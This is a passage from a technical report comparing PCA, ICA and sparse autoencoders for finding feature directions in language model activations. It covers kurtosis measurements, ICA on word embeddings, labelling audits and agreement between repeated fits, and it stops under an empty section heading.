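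The kurtosis within a row (one token's activation) can be large when the kurtosis across tokens is not, and vice versa. Suppose an activation has 1,280 coordinates, all Gaussian across tokens with standard deviation 1, and one of them has mean 20 while the others have mean 0. The kurtosis within a typical row is then about 74, but across tokens every direction has a kurtosis of 3, the value for a Gaussian. Conversely, suppose one sparse feature with a randomly chosen direction produces all the activations. The coordinates of a random direction look like Gaussian samples, so the kurtosis within each non-zero row is about 3, but the feature's direction has a very high kurtosis across tokens.

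In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) measured kurtosis within rows, across the coordinates of each activation. The residual stream is the running vector to which each layer of a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, adds its output. Layers read from it and write to it through arbitrary linear maps, so in theory its coordinate axes should be no more meaningful than any others. If each feature has a random direction, the coordinates of an activation should have a kurtosis of about 3.

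In a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 coordinates, the kurtosis averaged over many tokens was far above 3. A typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in a test batch of 131,072 tokens. After a fixed random rotation of the same activations, the kurtosis was almost exactly 3.

The rotation turns the feature directions along with the data, so the projection onto each direction stays the same and no features are lost. High kurtosis within rows shows that the network's own coordinates are special. The features may still be non-Gaussian even though the kurtosis is 3 after rotation.

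To find out why the coordinates are special, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah trained several variants of the model. Making the normalisation step independent of the coordinates left the heavy tails in place. They then inserted a fixed random rotation wherever a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. With the same rotation everywhere, the residual stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates that the layers used for their computations. When every read and write had its own rotation, only small tails remained. Both models performed as well as the original, so heavy tails in particular coordinates seem to be a side effect of training that the network doesn't need. The researchers tentatively attribute them to the optimiser, Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately and so treats the given coordinates differently from other axes, but they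 did not test this directly by changing the optimiser.

### Histograms of GPT-2 activations

*Basic Facts about Language Model Internals*, a 2023 survey of the GPT-2 models by the AI safety company Conjecture, includes histograms of the residual stream at an early and a middle layer of GPT-2 medium. Each histogram pools all coordinates over a sequence of tokens. The survey describes the histograms as nearly Gaussian with extreme outliers and attributes the near-Gaussian shape to the central limit theorem. The outliers occur in the same few coordinates across tokens and layers.

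Readers disputed the description in the comments. One found that exponential tails fitted some of the curves well and Gaussian tails did not. Another suggested a mixture of many Gaussians. A third reported, from unpublished measurements, tails between Gaussian and exponential, usually closer to exponential, and recommended the logistic distribution, which has an excess kurtosis of 1.2. This commenter also expected random directions to be more Gaussian, and had often seen strong skew or two separate peaks along directions that neurons had learned under a sparsity objective. Projection theory predicts this for sparse features, but the commenter's evidence is anecdotal.

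Heavier tails in a pooled histogram are not evidence for sparse features either, because the histogram cannot separate differences between coordinates from variation across tokens. If half of the coordinates are Gaussian with variance 1 and half are Gaussian with variance 4, the pooled values have an excess kurtosis of 1.08, almost that of the logistic distribution.

Conjecture also computed the covariance matrix of GPT-2 small's activations over about 10,000 sequences and found that its singular values roughly follow a power law. If the variances of 768 principal components fell off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, two independent activations would typically have a cosine of about 0.18 in absolute value, compared with 0.04 if all the variances were equal. Raw activations would then meet Diaconis and Freedman's orthogonality condition much less well than whitened ones. This alone may make their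 projections look less Gaussian, even if the features are equally sparse.

### Residual connections

In *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026) trace non-Gaussian coordinates partly to the architecture. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. Without this connection, each layer passes on only a mixture of many values. For independent inputs with excess kurtosis k, they prove that a dense orthogonal mixture of d values has excess kurtosis of order k/d. With a residual connection, the original value remains in the sum, so the kurtosis doesn't shrink as 1/d. Adding an independent Gaussian of equal variance, for instance, only reduces it from k to k/4, by the dilution formula.

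One experiment compared 24-layer models with and without residual connections. At layer 16, the model without them had an excess kurtosis of 0.259 (a Gaussian has 0), while the residual models had heavy tails and extreme outliers. In the residual model trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, the kurtosis kept growing during training. Training with KL Shampoo instead slowed this growth but left the activations heavy-tailed, which suggests that Adam is not the only cause of non-Gaussian coordinates. Removing residual connections is not enough by itself, because the near-Gaussian result also required orthogonal initial weights and an optimiser that, like KL Shampoo, normalises whole weight matrices.

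Ji and colleagues want near-Gaussian activations because values without outliers lose less accuracy when stored with few bits. The residual-free model may still have sparse features when its activations are near-Gaussian. In their theorem, the mixing matrix is orthogonal, so it only rotates the inputs. If those inputs are independent and non-Gaussian, ICA could undo the rotation and recover them, even though every coordinate of the mixture looks Gaussian.

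### ICA on word embeddings

A better test is to search for non-Gaussian directions and examine what they represent. Researchers have done this with word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors.

Musil and Mareček (2024), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, trained 512-dimensional word2vec embeddings on a large corpus of news and parliamentary text and ran FastICA on them with 512 components. They assessed the components with a word-intruder test. A judge sees four words from one extreme of a component and an intruder from another component, and has to pick the intruder. This is easy only if the four words have something in common. They tested both extremes of every component, 1,024 extremes in all.

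| Judge | Original coordinates | PCA | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 31% | not tested | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28% | 27% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | not tested | 51% |

Random guessing would give 20%. Musil and Mareček put the realistic maximum near 50%, because they expect only one end of a component to have a meaning. About 361 of the 512 components were one-sided, with most of their highest-scoring words at the same end. Sparse features that are never negative would produce this pattern. Some components had broad meanings, such as sounds or animals. Words such as "growl", "barking" and "purr" scored highly on both of these. Other components reflected the corpus, such as one for the surnames of famous people called David.

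Good intruder scores do not prove that ICA found features. As the earlier calculation showed, a search for non-Gaussian directions in a finite sample can return the direction of a single data point. In an embedding, the words nearest to any given word are usually related to it, so a spurious direction like this could still pass the intruder test.

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) provide stronger evidence in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*. They applied FastICA with the log cosh contrast to 300-dimensional English embeddings. In scatter plots, the ICA axes lined up with long spikes of words, such as one for cars and one for Italian things, with "ferrari" scoring highly on both. The PCA axes showed a rounder cloud, except for a few leading ones related to word frequency. Both sets of plots show the same whitened data in different rotations, so the covariance matrix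 cannot explain the difference.

The skewness and kurtosis were also much higher along the ICA axes, but this is less informative because ICA selects axes for being non-Gaussian. The sample also repeated frequent words, which could create some spikes by itself. On an automatic intruder test, where a higher score means an axis's top words are more consistent in meaning, ICA scored 1.57, varimax 1.26 and PCA 1.13.

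Yamagiwa and colleagues ran a more demanding test by comparing languages. They took separately trained embeddings for seven languages, including English, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, with 50,000 words each. They ran ICA on each language alone and only then used translation pairs to match its axes with the English ones. Many ICA axes had a close counterpart in the other languages, with meanings such as first names, ships or plants, but the PCA axes matched much less well. If the embeddings were Gaussian, ICA would return an arbitrary rotation for each language, and there would be no reason for the axes to match. Directions that fit a single word by chance are also unlikely to match across languages.

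They then used the matched axes to translate words from English into five European languages. The table gives the percentage of words for which the first answer was correct, before and after they applied an arbitrary linear transformation to each language's embeddings.

| Method | Original embeddings | After random transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map fitted to translation pairs | 84.7 | 55.3 |
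| Rotation fitted to translation pairs | 85.0 | 18.7 |
| ICA with matched axes | 19.5 | 18.6 |
| PCA with matched axes | 0.9 | 0.6 |

ICA's score barely changes in the second column, as expected, because whitening removes the effect of any invertible linear transformation up to a rotation. Yamagiwa and colleagues overstate the result when they call ICA comparable to the supervised methods. ICA equals the fitted rotation only after the random transformations, and on the original embeddings it translates less than a quarter as many words correctly as the fitted rotation does. The languages share enough non-Gaussian structure to align many axes, but far too little to align every word.

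The ICA axes also matched across different kinds of model. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the English word embeddings with activations from five image models and with 100,000 activations from BERT, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence. ICA aligned these better than PCA did. The BERT comparison is the closest to the setting of sparse autoencoders because its samples are tokens in context. But ICA returns at most one axis per dimension, so these experiments cannot show whether the models represent more features than dimensions.

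### Dependence between the components

Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, found that the ICA components of embeddings are not independent. They would be if the embeddings were a linear mixture of independent features, with no more features than dimensions. For components Sᵢ and Sⱼ scaled to variance 1, the researchers computed the average of Sᵢ²Sⱼ², which is 1 if the two are independent. It was 1.93 for a component about dishes and one about beer, and 2.32 for one about DNA and one about acids. It was 0.99 for the dishes component and an unrelated one about statesmen and astronomers.

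Pairs of components with high values tend to be related in meaning. Oyama and colleagues took 100 components and had GPT-4o mini compare each with two others, the one it was most dependent on and a random one from the least dependent 30%. The model judged the most dependent component to be more closely related in 69% of comparisons and the random one in 27%.

For three-valued features, a value of 1.93 means that the two are active together 1.93 times as often as they would be if they were independent. If each is active on 2% of words, the dishes feature is active on 3.9% of the words where the beer feature is active, instead of 2%. The example of two small brain regions suggested that dependence this weak between rare features need not move the ICA solution far from the true directions. But Comon's theorem no longer guarantees that ICA will find those directions, and strong dependence can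 lead it to the wrong pair, as it did with mutually exclusive features.

Superposition could also leave the components dependent, because several components would then contain parts of the same feature. For example, if three independent features of kurtosis 47 were spaced 120° apart in a plane, the product of squares would average 8.8 for any two perpendicular axes after whitening. The most dependent components are related in meaning, which favours co-occurrence as the explanation. It doesn't rule out superposition, though, since a network might also place related features along overlapping directions.

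### Dependence along a text

Static word embeddings have no order, but a language model's activations come from consecutive tokens of a text. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, measured how activations change over the course of a text in two language models. The correlation between the activations at two tokens depended on where the tokens were in the text as well as how far apart they were. The intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many numbers are needed to describe the activations at a given position, rose steadily with position. It stayed nearly constant in an artificial series built to be stationary, meaning that its statistics do not change over time.

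Up to 100 preceding activations together explained up to about 80% of the variance of the current one. This figure exaggerates the dependence, because 100 directions can capture much of the variance even when activations are unrelated over time. If the variances in a 2,304-dimensional layer fell off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the best 100 fixed directions would explain 62%. The dependence is still real, since Lubana and colleagues report more structure in the activations than in their stationary series.

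Correlation between samples does not invalidate ICA or dictionary learning, but it can make sample averages converge more slowly. If a feature fires 1,000 times in a million tokens and the firings are independent, the relative error of the count is about 3%. If the firings come in runs of 50 because the feature tracks the topic of a passage, there are only 20 independent runs, and the error is about 22%. Taking a few tokens from each of many documents avoids most of this loss of precision.

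Changing statistics are a more serious problem, because they can make activations non-Gaussian without revealing any feature directions. Suppose independent Gaussian features all have variance 0.5 in the first half of every text and 1.5 in the second half. In the pooled and whitened data, every direction has an excess kurtosis of 0.75, so no rotation is better than any other. The pooled features are also dependent, because their variances rise together, and the average of sᵢ²sⱼ² for two different features is 1.25 instead of 1. Non-Gaussian activations are therefore necessary for ICA but not sufficient. Kurtosis or some other statistic must also differ between directions.

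Lubana and colleagues point out that the SAE loss is a sum over tokens. Read as a probability model, it assumes that codes at different positions are independent and have the same distribution, so the expected number of active latents cannot depend on position. If later tokens carry more active features, a fixed limit on active latents that suits the start of a text will be too low later on. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed in experiments that too low a limit mixes correlated features, although nobody has shown that this happens at late positions in real text. Apart from this possible effect, a wrong assumption about how codes vary across positions does not imply that the learned dictionary is wrong.

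Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a part predicted from the preceding tokens and a sparse remainder. On activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, it explained 79% of the variance on web text, the same as a BatchTopK SAE. Its predicted part had a similarity of 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the slowly changing half of the signal, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for three ordinary SAEs. Its codes also grouped the tokens of a story by event, while SAE codes tended to group them by word. These results show that ordinary SAE codes represent slow changes poorly, but not that the new dictionary is closer to the true one. The method also still assumes that the sparse remainder is independent from token to token.

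## PCA, ICA and sparse autoencoders compared on language models

The true features of a language model are unknown, so researchers compare PCA, ICA and SAEs by testing whether someone can describe what a direction responds to, whether a few directions are enough to detect a concept, and whether editing a few of them changes the model's output as intended. None of these tests proves that a direction is a column of the dictionary A. Comparing PCA with ICA is still informative because, with equal numbers of components, the two methods usually span the same space, and after whitening they differ only by a rotation.

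### Automated interpretation scores in 2023

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They compared the SAE features with four baselines: the layer's own coordinates, random directions, PCA and ICA. GPT-4 wrote a description of each feature based on five text fragments that activated the feature strongly. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activation on every token of ten new fragments, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

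In the early layers of the residual stream, the SAE features scored far higher than every baseline. ICA, the best baseline, matched the SAEs at layer 4, and in the final layer the SAEs had almost no advantage.

Dictionaries with fewer columns than the layer has dimensions produced features about as interpretable as those from larger dictionaries. The SAEs' advantage therefore didn't depend on having more features than dimensions, so it isn't evidence of superposition.

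The ICA baseline may also have been weaker than necessary. Because ICA converged slowly, Cunningham and colleagues gave it only about 4 million residual-stream activations, while the SAEs had between 5 and 50 million. That sample was probably large enough, since 4 million is about 15 times m² for a layer with m = 512 dimensions. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) attribute the weakness to the software, a standard FastICA routine that often fails to converge on language model activations.

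Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether heavy-tailed features are easier to interpret. They report the correlation between a feature's kurtosis and its interpretability score as 0.24 in one place and 0.15 in another. Even at 0.24, kurtosis would account for only about 6% of the variation in scores. They suggest that ICA beat the other baselines because it searches for non-Gaussian directions. This is plausible, but such a weak correlation is little evidence for it.

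In a second experiment, Cunningham and colleagues edited features in Pythia-410M as it completed sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where the context determines the name that follows. They ran the model on a second sentence with a different name, copied the values of selected features from the second run into the first, and measured how close the output came to that of the second run. At layer 11, they needed fewer SAE features than principal components to get equally close, and the edits were smaller. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage.

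The sparser dictionaries, however, gave less accurate reconstructions, so they could not bring the output as close to the target. Copying all the principal components would reproduce the second activation exactly. The experiment did not include ICA, so we can't tell from it whether the difference came from sparse codes or simply from better axes.

### Fitting ICA to three newer models

In June 2026, Liu and Han revisited ICA with a faster version of FastICA that uses the log cosh contrast. They fitted it separately to each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. Each fit used one million activations, sampled from random positions in 10,000 documents.

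This is a small sample by the standards of dictionary learning. The public SAEs for Gemma 2 were each trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens. A feature that fires on one token in 100,000 would appear about ten times in Liu and Han's sample and 40,000 times in 4 billion tokens, so we should expect ICA Lens to find common features and miss most rare ones.

Unmodified FastICA converged on only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers. Liu and Han raised this to 10 by dividing each activation vector by its length and accepting a fit once 95% of the components had stopped moving, rather than all of them. For layers that still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again. Such a reduction usually keeps the leading principal components, which again can discard rare features.

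Dividing by length makes the fit more stable because a few tokens have extremely long activations that would otherwise dominate the whitening step. It also changes the model that ICA is fitting. Without noise,

x/‖x‖ = A(s/‖x‖),

so the columns of A are unchanged and a feature that was zero is still zero. Independence does not survive. Suppose two features have orthogonal directions. If the first has the value 3 and the second is inactive, the first has the value 1 after normalisation. If the second is active with the value 4, the activation has length 5 and the first feature's value drops to 0.6. Hillar and Sommer's theorem, which relies on sparsity, could still apply to the normalised data, but Comon's theorem no longer applies exactly. When many features are active at once, the length varies less and the dependence is weaker.

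Normalisation also discards any information carried only in the length of the activation vector. This may be a small loss, because transformer layers rescale their input before using it. But the length of the residual stream determines how much the next layer's contribution can change the stream's direction, and ICA Lens cannot represent this effect.

### Kurtosis of random, SAE and ICA directions

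In each layer, Liu and Han projected the normalised activations onto 32,768 random directions, the decoder columns of public SAEs, and the ICA directions. In all three models, the median excess kurtosis was close to zero for random directions, clearly higher for SAE columns, and generally highest for ICA.

Projection theory predicts the result for random directions, and normalisation contributes to it by removing differences in length. The SAE columns have elevated kurtosis even though the SAE loss contains no kurtosis term, which supports the view that sparse coding and ICA respond to related structure.

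ICA's lead over the SAEs is much less informative, because ICA selects directions for being non-Gaussian. The comparison also favours ICA for a geometric reason. An ICA component reads its value along a direction chosen to cancel the other components, while an SAE's decoder column is the direction along which a feature is written. Take the earlier example of two features 60° apart, each with excess kurtosis 47. A reading direction perpendicular to a₂ isolates the first feature and has kurtosis 47. Projecting onto a₁ itself gives s₁ + 0.5s₂, with kurtosis

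47 · (1 + 0.5⁴)/(1 + 0.5²)² = 32.

Two methods that had found exactly the same dictionary could therefore differ by this much.

Individual kurtosis values are available for 150 components that Liu and Han sampled at random for labelling. In each model, the median excess kurtosis of the 50 sampled components is between 17 and 24. The three-valued feature used throughout this report would have an excess kurtosis of 20 if it fired on about 4% of tokens. The medians are well above the spurious kurtosis in the direction of a single activation vector, which is about 0.6 in GPT-2's 768 dimensions and 5.3 in Gemma's 2,304 for a million samples.

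### Labelling the components

Annotators examined the 150 components, 50 from each model, including some from the embedding layers. For each component, they inspected its strongest examples, proposed a label, and wrote sentences that should or should not activate it. One GPT-2 component, labelled "gaming language", scored 21.5 on advice about fighting a dragon in a video game and 0.2 on a sentence with similar grammar about waiting for dinner guests.

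The annotators found a usable label for 142 of the 150 components and had high confidence in 127 of these labels. A second auditor tested those 127 labels with new sentences and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported. About two thirds of all the components responded to particular words, word forms or short phrases. Others tracked citations, legal documents, repeated section headings or the subject of a text.

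Liu and Han call the labellers "expert annotators" but do not identify them. The second auditor saw the original label before testing it, which makes agreement more likely. More importantly, annotators did not label principal components, SAE latents or random directions under the same protocol, so we don't know how many of those would also have received confident labels. The audit is good evidence that people can describe most ICA components, but we can't use it to rank ICA against other methods.

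Ten of the 150 audited components had an excess kurtosis between −1.2 and 1.2. Six of these received no clear label and three received a low-confidence one, while only six of the other 140 had either outcome. This fits the theory well, since ICA returns arbitrary mixtures of nearly Gaussian features. However, the annotators' software displayed each component's kurtosis, which may have influenced their confidence.

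Liu and Han measured how much preceding text a component needs before it responds to a token, and found that components with higher kurtosis needed less, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. The most extreme component in the GPT-2 sample, with a kurtosis of 298, responds to the word "after". A trigger like this is easy to recognise from a few examples, which may be why kurtosis and interpretability scores are correlated. A component that depends on a whole paragraph may be just as important in the model but harder to label.

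### Concept detection, targeted edits and overlap

Liu and Han also compared ICA with public SAEs on sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation, two of the measures that Chanin checked against planted features. ICA and PCA components can take negative values, so Liu and Han split each component into a positive and a negative side.

In sparse probing, ICA was competitive with the SAEs in all three models and consistently better than PCA. It also beat ITDA, a dictionary method that needs little training. On one Gemma layer, where suitable SAEs were available, ICA outperformed Matryoshka SAEs restricted to smaller dictionaries.

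ICA's near tie with SAEs is weak evidence about the directions, because Korznikov and colleagues found that even SAEs with random decoder columns were good at sparse probing. The comparison with PCA is stronger evidence, because PCA and ICA both compute values linearly from the activations, and ICA's main advantage is its choice of axes. Its axes evidently concentrate information about these concepts in fewer coordinates than PCA's do.

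In targeted probe perturbation, ICA did better than the SAEs when N, the number of features switched off, was small or moderate. The SAEs matched or outperformed it at large N.

Part of this pattern comes from the sizes of the dictionaries. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, so ICA has at most 768 components, or 1,536 if their positive and negative sides are counted separately. Switching off 500 of these sides removes about a third of the dictionary, while switching off 500 latents in an SAE with 16,384 removes 3%. The same value of N therefore doesn't mean the same amount of editing. Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by also comparing the size of the edits. Liu and Han themselves advise against relying on this test alone, citing Chanin's work, in which the test's standard setting had no correlation with recovery of planted features.

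Liu and Han tested whether ICA and SAEs find the same directions by matching each ICA component with the closest SAE column in the same layer. Most of the cosine similarities were moderate. Among the audited components, the median was between 0.42 and 0.44 in each model, and the highest values were between 0.68 and 0.75. If the SAE columns were random, the expected closest match in 768 dimensions would be about 0.15. Real columns tend to lie along high-variance directions, so the appropriate chance level is probably higher, but the overlap is unlikely to be accidental.

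Two directions with a cosine of 0.43 are about 65° apart, but they can still respond to the same thing. The "after" component has an SAE neighbour with a cosine of 0.44, and this neighbour was the most active latent on the component's strongest example. The components with the worst matches, at cosines of about 0.1, had neighbours that were inactive on the components' strongest examples.

ICA also cannot return more components than the activations have dimensions. If a layer has 20,000 features in 768 dimensions, at least 19,232 of them have no component of their own, however well the algorithm converges. Some ICA components might therefore be mixtures of related features. This could explain why ICA scores often vary smoothly over a passage about money, while SAE latents peak at single words. But these components might also be single features that stay active throughout the passage, and the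 comparison cannot distinguish the two cases.

### The case for PCA

PCA does badly when people want each axis to have a meaning, but it is a better choice when they want to capture most of an activation with few numbers, because it minimises the squared error. If the variances of 768 principal components fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the first fifty explain 62% of the variance, and they are the same fifty for every input.

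An SAE with 32 active latents out of 24,576 also uses few numbers per activation, but the active latents change from token to token. If all combinations were equally likely, recording which latents are active would take about 350 bits in addition to the bits for their values, so a sparse code is short only if we don't count the bits that identify the active latents.

Some structure is also dense and low-dimensional. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) used both PCA and their own method to find several directions in GPT-2 small that track a token's position in the text. Of the first four directions from their method, one marked the first token, one rose steadily with position, and two varied with position in waves. Position explained about 97% of the variance in these four directions.

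A sparse code represents such structure awkwardly. Suppose activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. Two principal components reconstruct every point exactly. If only one non-negative latent may be active at a time, four evenly spaced latents leave an error of 18%, eight leave 5% and sixteen leave 1.3%. A researcher who inspected the sixteen latents individually might label each with a range of positions and miss that the ranges form a circle.

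Another objection to judging methods by the clarity of individual features is that an SAE latent can have a perfect description and still account for very little of what the model does. If 16,384 latents together explain 85% of the variance, each explains about 0.005% on average. Someone with time to study 50 directions would cover about 0.3% of the variance with average latents, compared with 62% with the principal components above. The SAE may also leave out something the model needs. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with SAE reconstructions, the model's perplexity, which measures its uncertainty about the next token, rose from 25 to 40, a large loss in performance.

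But a component can cover variance without explaining it. Bushnaq and colleagues found the GPT-2 directions from PCA and from their own method hard to interpret, apart from the directions for position. One direction from their method responded most strongly to the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H, but neither pattern explained its moderate activations. If we count only variance for which someone has a tested explanation, PCA's advantage largely disappears, and neither method comes close to a full account of a language model.

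Variance is also an imperfect guide to importance. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, note that PCA and SAEs each impose their own cutoff on what counts as relevant, such as a variance threshold for PCA and a sparsity level for SAEs. They argue that a good cutoff should match the finest detail the network has learned. They also suggest that networks may treat many low-variance directions as unimportant fluctuations. This cannot be true of every low-variance direction if rare features matter, because a rare feature adds very little variance.

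### How a sparsity penalty treats dense variation

A sparsity penalty can remove dense structure even when the dictionary is perfect. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, prove this for a simple model of the activations produced by reasoning text:

h = av₁ + bg.

The first term represents a stable cue, such as the word "wait", with a fixed direction v₁. The second represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as phrasing and the order of steps. The vector g is Gaussian, spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, with an average squared length of 1. The dictionary contains all k directions, which are orthogonal, so without a penalty the code would reconstruct h exactly.

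The ℓ₁ penalty shrinks each coefficient by λ/2, as before, and sets those smaller than λ/2 to zero. The cue occupies one large coefficient and loses only part of its value. The varied part has coefficients of typical size b/√(k − 1), which become smaller as the number of directions grows, until nearly all fall below the threshold. Ma and colleagues prove that the average squared length of what remains is at most

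b² √(2/π) exp(−u²/2)/u,  with u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b).

When a = b = 1, the cue and the varied part have the same average squared length. With λ = 0.5, the cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.75, so the cue keeps 56% of its squared length. The exact averages for the varied part are as follows.

| Directions in the varied part | Typical size of each coefficient | Squared length kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 42% |
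| 16 | 0.25 | 15% |
| 64 | 0.125 | 1.2% |

The varied part is Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, so PCA would need one component per dimension to keep all of it, and neither PCA nor ICA could find meaningful axes within it. In this model, then, the sparsity penalty removes a subspace that has no identifiable features but may carry much of the information about how the language model reasons.

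Ma and colleagues describe their model as idealised and use it to motivate experiments. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, they selected SAE latents that were much more active on reasoning text than on other text. Between 45% and 90% of these latents responded when the researchers inserted a few associated tokens into non-reasoning text. This is consistent with the theorem but doesn't test its mechanism, because selecting latents this way may favour verbal cues regardless of the penalty. A direct test would vary the penalty and check whether the latents become more dependent on single words.

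### Adding gradients to the covariance

Bushnaq and colleagues used the network's computation, rather than higher-order statistics, to determine the rotation. Their Local Interaction Basis combines the covariance of a layer's activations with a similar matrix for the gradients, which measure how strongly each direction affects the next layer.

1. Centre the activations, discard directions with almost no variance, and whiten the rest.
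2. For every input, compute the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the next layer's features with respect to the whitened coordinates.
3. Average JᵀJ over all inputs and rotate the coordinates to the eigenvectors of the result.
4. Discard directions that have almost no effect on the next layer, and scale the others by the size of their effect.

The basis for each layer depends on the one after it, so the calculation starts at the final layer and works backwards.

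To see when this could identify features, write the whitened activation as y = Qs with an orthogonal matrix Q, and let Jₛ hold the derivatives with respect to the features. The chain rule gives J = JₛQᵀ, so

E[JᵀJ] = Q E[JₛᵀJₛ] Qᵀ.

If E[JₛᵀJₛ] is diagonal with distinct entries, the eigenvectors are the columns of Q, which are the feature directions. The method works even for Gaussian features. Suppose whitening returns the sum and difference of two features, each divided by √2, and the next layer responds to the first feature with strength 3 and, through a separate output, to the second with strength 1. The matrix of gradients then has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Its eigenvalues are 9 and 1, and its eigenvectors lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are the directions of the two features.

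However, the condition is demanding because, on average, any two features must affect the next layer in unrelated ways and their effects must differ in size. If the next layer responds mainly to the sum of "French" and "dog", the method returns the sum. Like PCA and ICA, the method cannot return more directions than there are dimensions.

The method worked best on small image classifiers. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of labelled pictures, it isolated a direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, whereas PCA spread this distinction over several components. Setting the activation along this direction to its average for the correct category raised one network's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that the network uses the direction to tell animals from vehicles. The connections between layers were also sparser than with PCA in every network tested.

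On small transformers trained to do modular addition, the new basis excluded more directions that had no effect on the output. But in four of the five transformers, its leading directions were no more likely than PCA's to correspond to a single frequency, the natural unit of the algorithm these models learn.

On GPT-2 small, the method offered little improvement over PCA. A random selection of its directions was about as hard to interpret as PCA's. With either basis, the researchers could remove 80 to 95% of the connections between layers before the loss rose by 0.1, and the new basis allowed only slightly more removals. They concluded that the method in its current form is not suitable for large language models, and judged SAE features easier to interpret.

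This failure may have occurred because the layer has more features than dimensions, because the features affect the next layer in related ways, or because the sample was too small. Bushnaq and colleagues could use more data on TinyStories-1M, a much smaller language model, and there the connections were consistently sparser than with PCA. They still considered an improvement of that size too small to make GPT-2's connections understandable.

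### Tasks that need axes and tasks that need only a subspace

A task needs identified axes if rotating the coordinates would change its result. A linear classifier that uses all the coordinates of a whitened activation y, with output w·y, does not need them. After a rotation, the weights Qᵀw applied to Qᵀy give the same output, and a penalty on squared weights also stays the same. The classifier therefore works equally well with whitened PCA and ICA coordinates. The choice of axes matters when the classifier may use only five coordinates, and ICA outperformed PCA in that setting.

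| Task | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Compress activations with small squared error | Subspace |
| Train a linear classifier on all coordinates | Subspace |
| Detect activations far from the usual distribution | Covariance matrix |
| Remove a circle or plane that encodes position | Subspace |
| Detect a concept from a few coordinates | Axes |
| Attach a description to each direction | Axes |
| Change one feature without changing the others | Axes |
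| Trace which features in one layer affect those in the next | Axes |

For the tasks in the first half of the table, the rotation ambiguity doesn't matter and PCA is usually the simplest choice. Superposition limits this approach, because the directions of thousands of features in a 768-dimensional layer may together span the whole space. The subspace alone then gives no information about individual features.

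Labelled examples can make it unnecessary to find all the axes. For example, a researcher can detect French text by training a classifier on French and English sentences, without decomposing the activations. Unsupervised methods become necessary when nobody knows which concepts to look for. The axes they find have to be correct, or at least useful. If the labels are to last, the same axes should also reappear when someone retrains the method.

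ICA is a reasonable first choice for exploring a language model's activations because it takes little compute and finds common, clearly non-Gaussian directions. An SAE is better for finding rare features, or more features than dimensions, because it can train on billions of tokens and its dictionary can have any number of columns.

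## Whether repeated fits and control networks support the features found

Nobody can compare a dictionary learned from a language model with the true one, but researchers can fit the dictionary twice and compare the results. If the features are identifiable and the method finds them, the two learned dictionaries have the form D = APΛ and D′ = AP′Λ′. Here P and P′ reorder the columns of A, and the diagonal matrices Λ and Λ′ change their signs and lengths. It follows that

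D′ = D(PΛ)⁻¹P′Λ′,

so D′ has the same columns as D up to order, sign and scale. If two runs disagree beyond this, either the features are not identifiable or at least one run failed to find them.

Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because both runs can make the same error. For two features 60° apart, PCA returns the horizontal and vertical axes every time, neither of which is a feature.

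In practice, runs agree only partly. If learned columns from two runs each have a cosine of c with the same feature, and their errors are unrelated, their cosine with each other is about c². The usual threshold for a match between runs is 0.7, so two columns that just meet it would each have a cosine of about 0.84 with the feature, or an angle of 33°.

### Causes of disagreement

The data, the optimiser and the dictionary size can each make runs disagree. An experimenter can separate these causes by changing one at a time.

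| Cause | Change to make | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The data fit several dictionaries equally well | Train for longer | The dictionaries still differ but reach the same loss, and often span the same subspaces |
| The optimiser stops too early or at a poor solution | Train for longer, or keep the runs with the lowest loss | Agreement rises |
| The dictionary has too many columns | Remove columns | Agreement rises |
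| The dictionary has too few columns | Add columns | Features that only some runs had found now appear in most |

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested the effect of dictionary size on artificial data with eight features active at a time. They matched the learned columns one to one with the planted features, and also with the columns from another run. With 160 latents for 80 features, the average cosine was 0.95 with the planted features but only 0.77 between runs. The first average covers only the 80 best-matched columns, while the second covers all 160. If the best-matched columns have an average cosine of about 0.95² = 0.90 between runs, the other 80 average only about 0.64.

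With 80 latents for 800 features, the averages were 0.75 and 0.60. A low score between runs can therefore come from a dictionary that is too large or too small, and telling which requires further runs at other sizes.

### SAEs trained from different seeds

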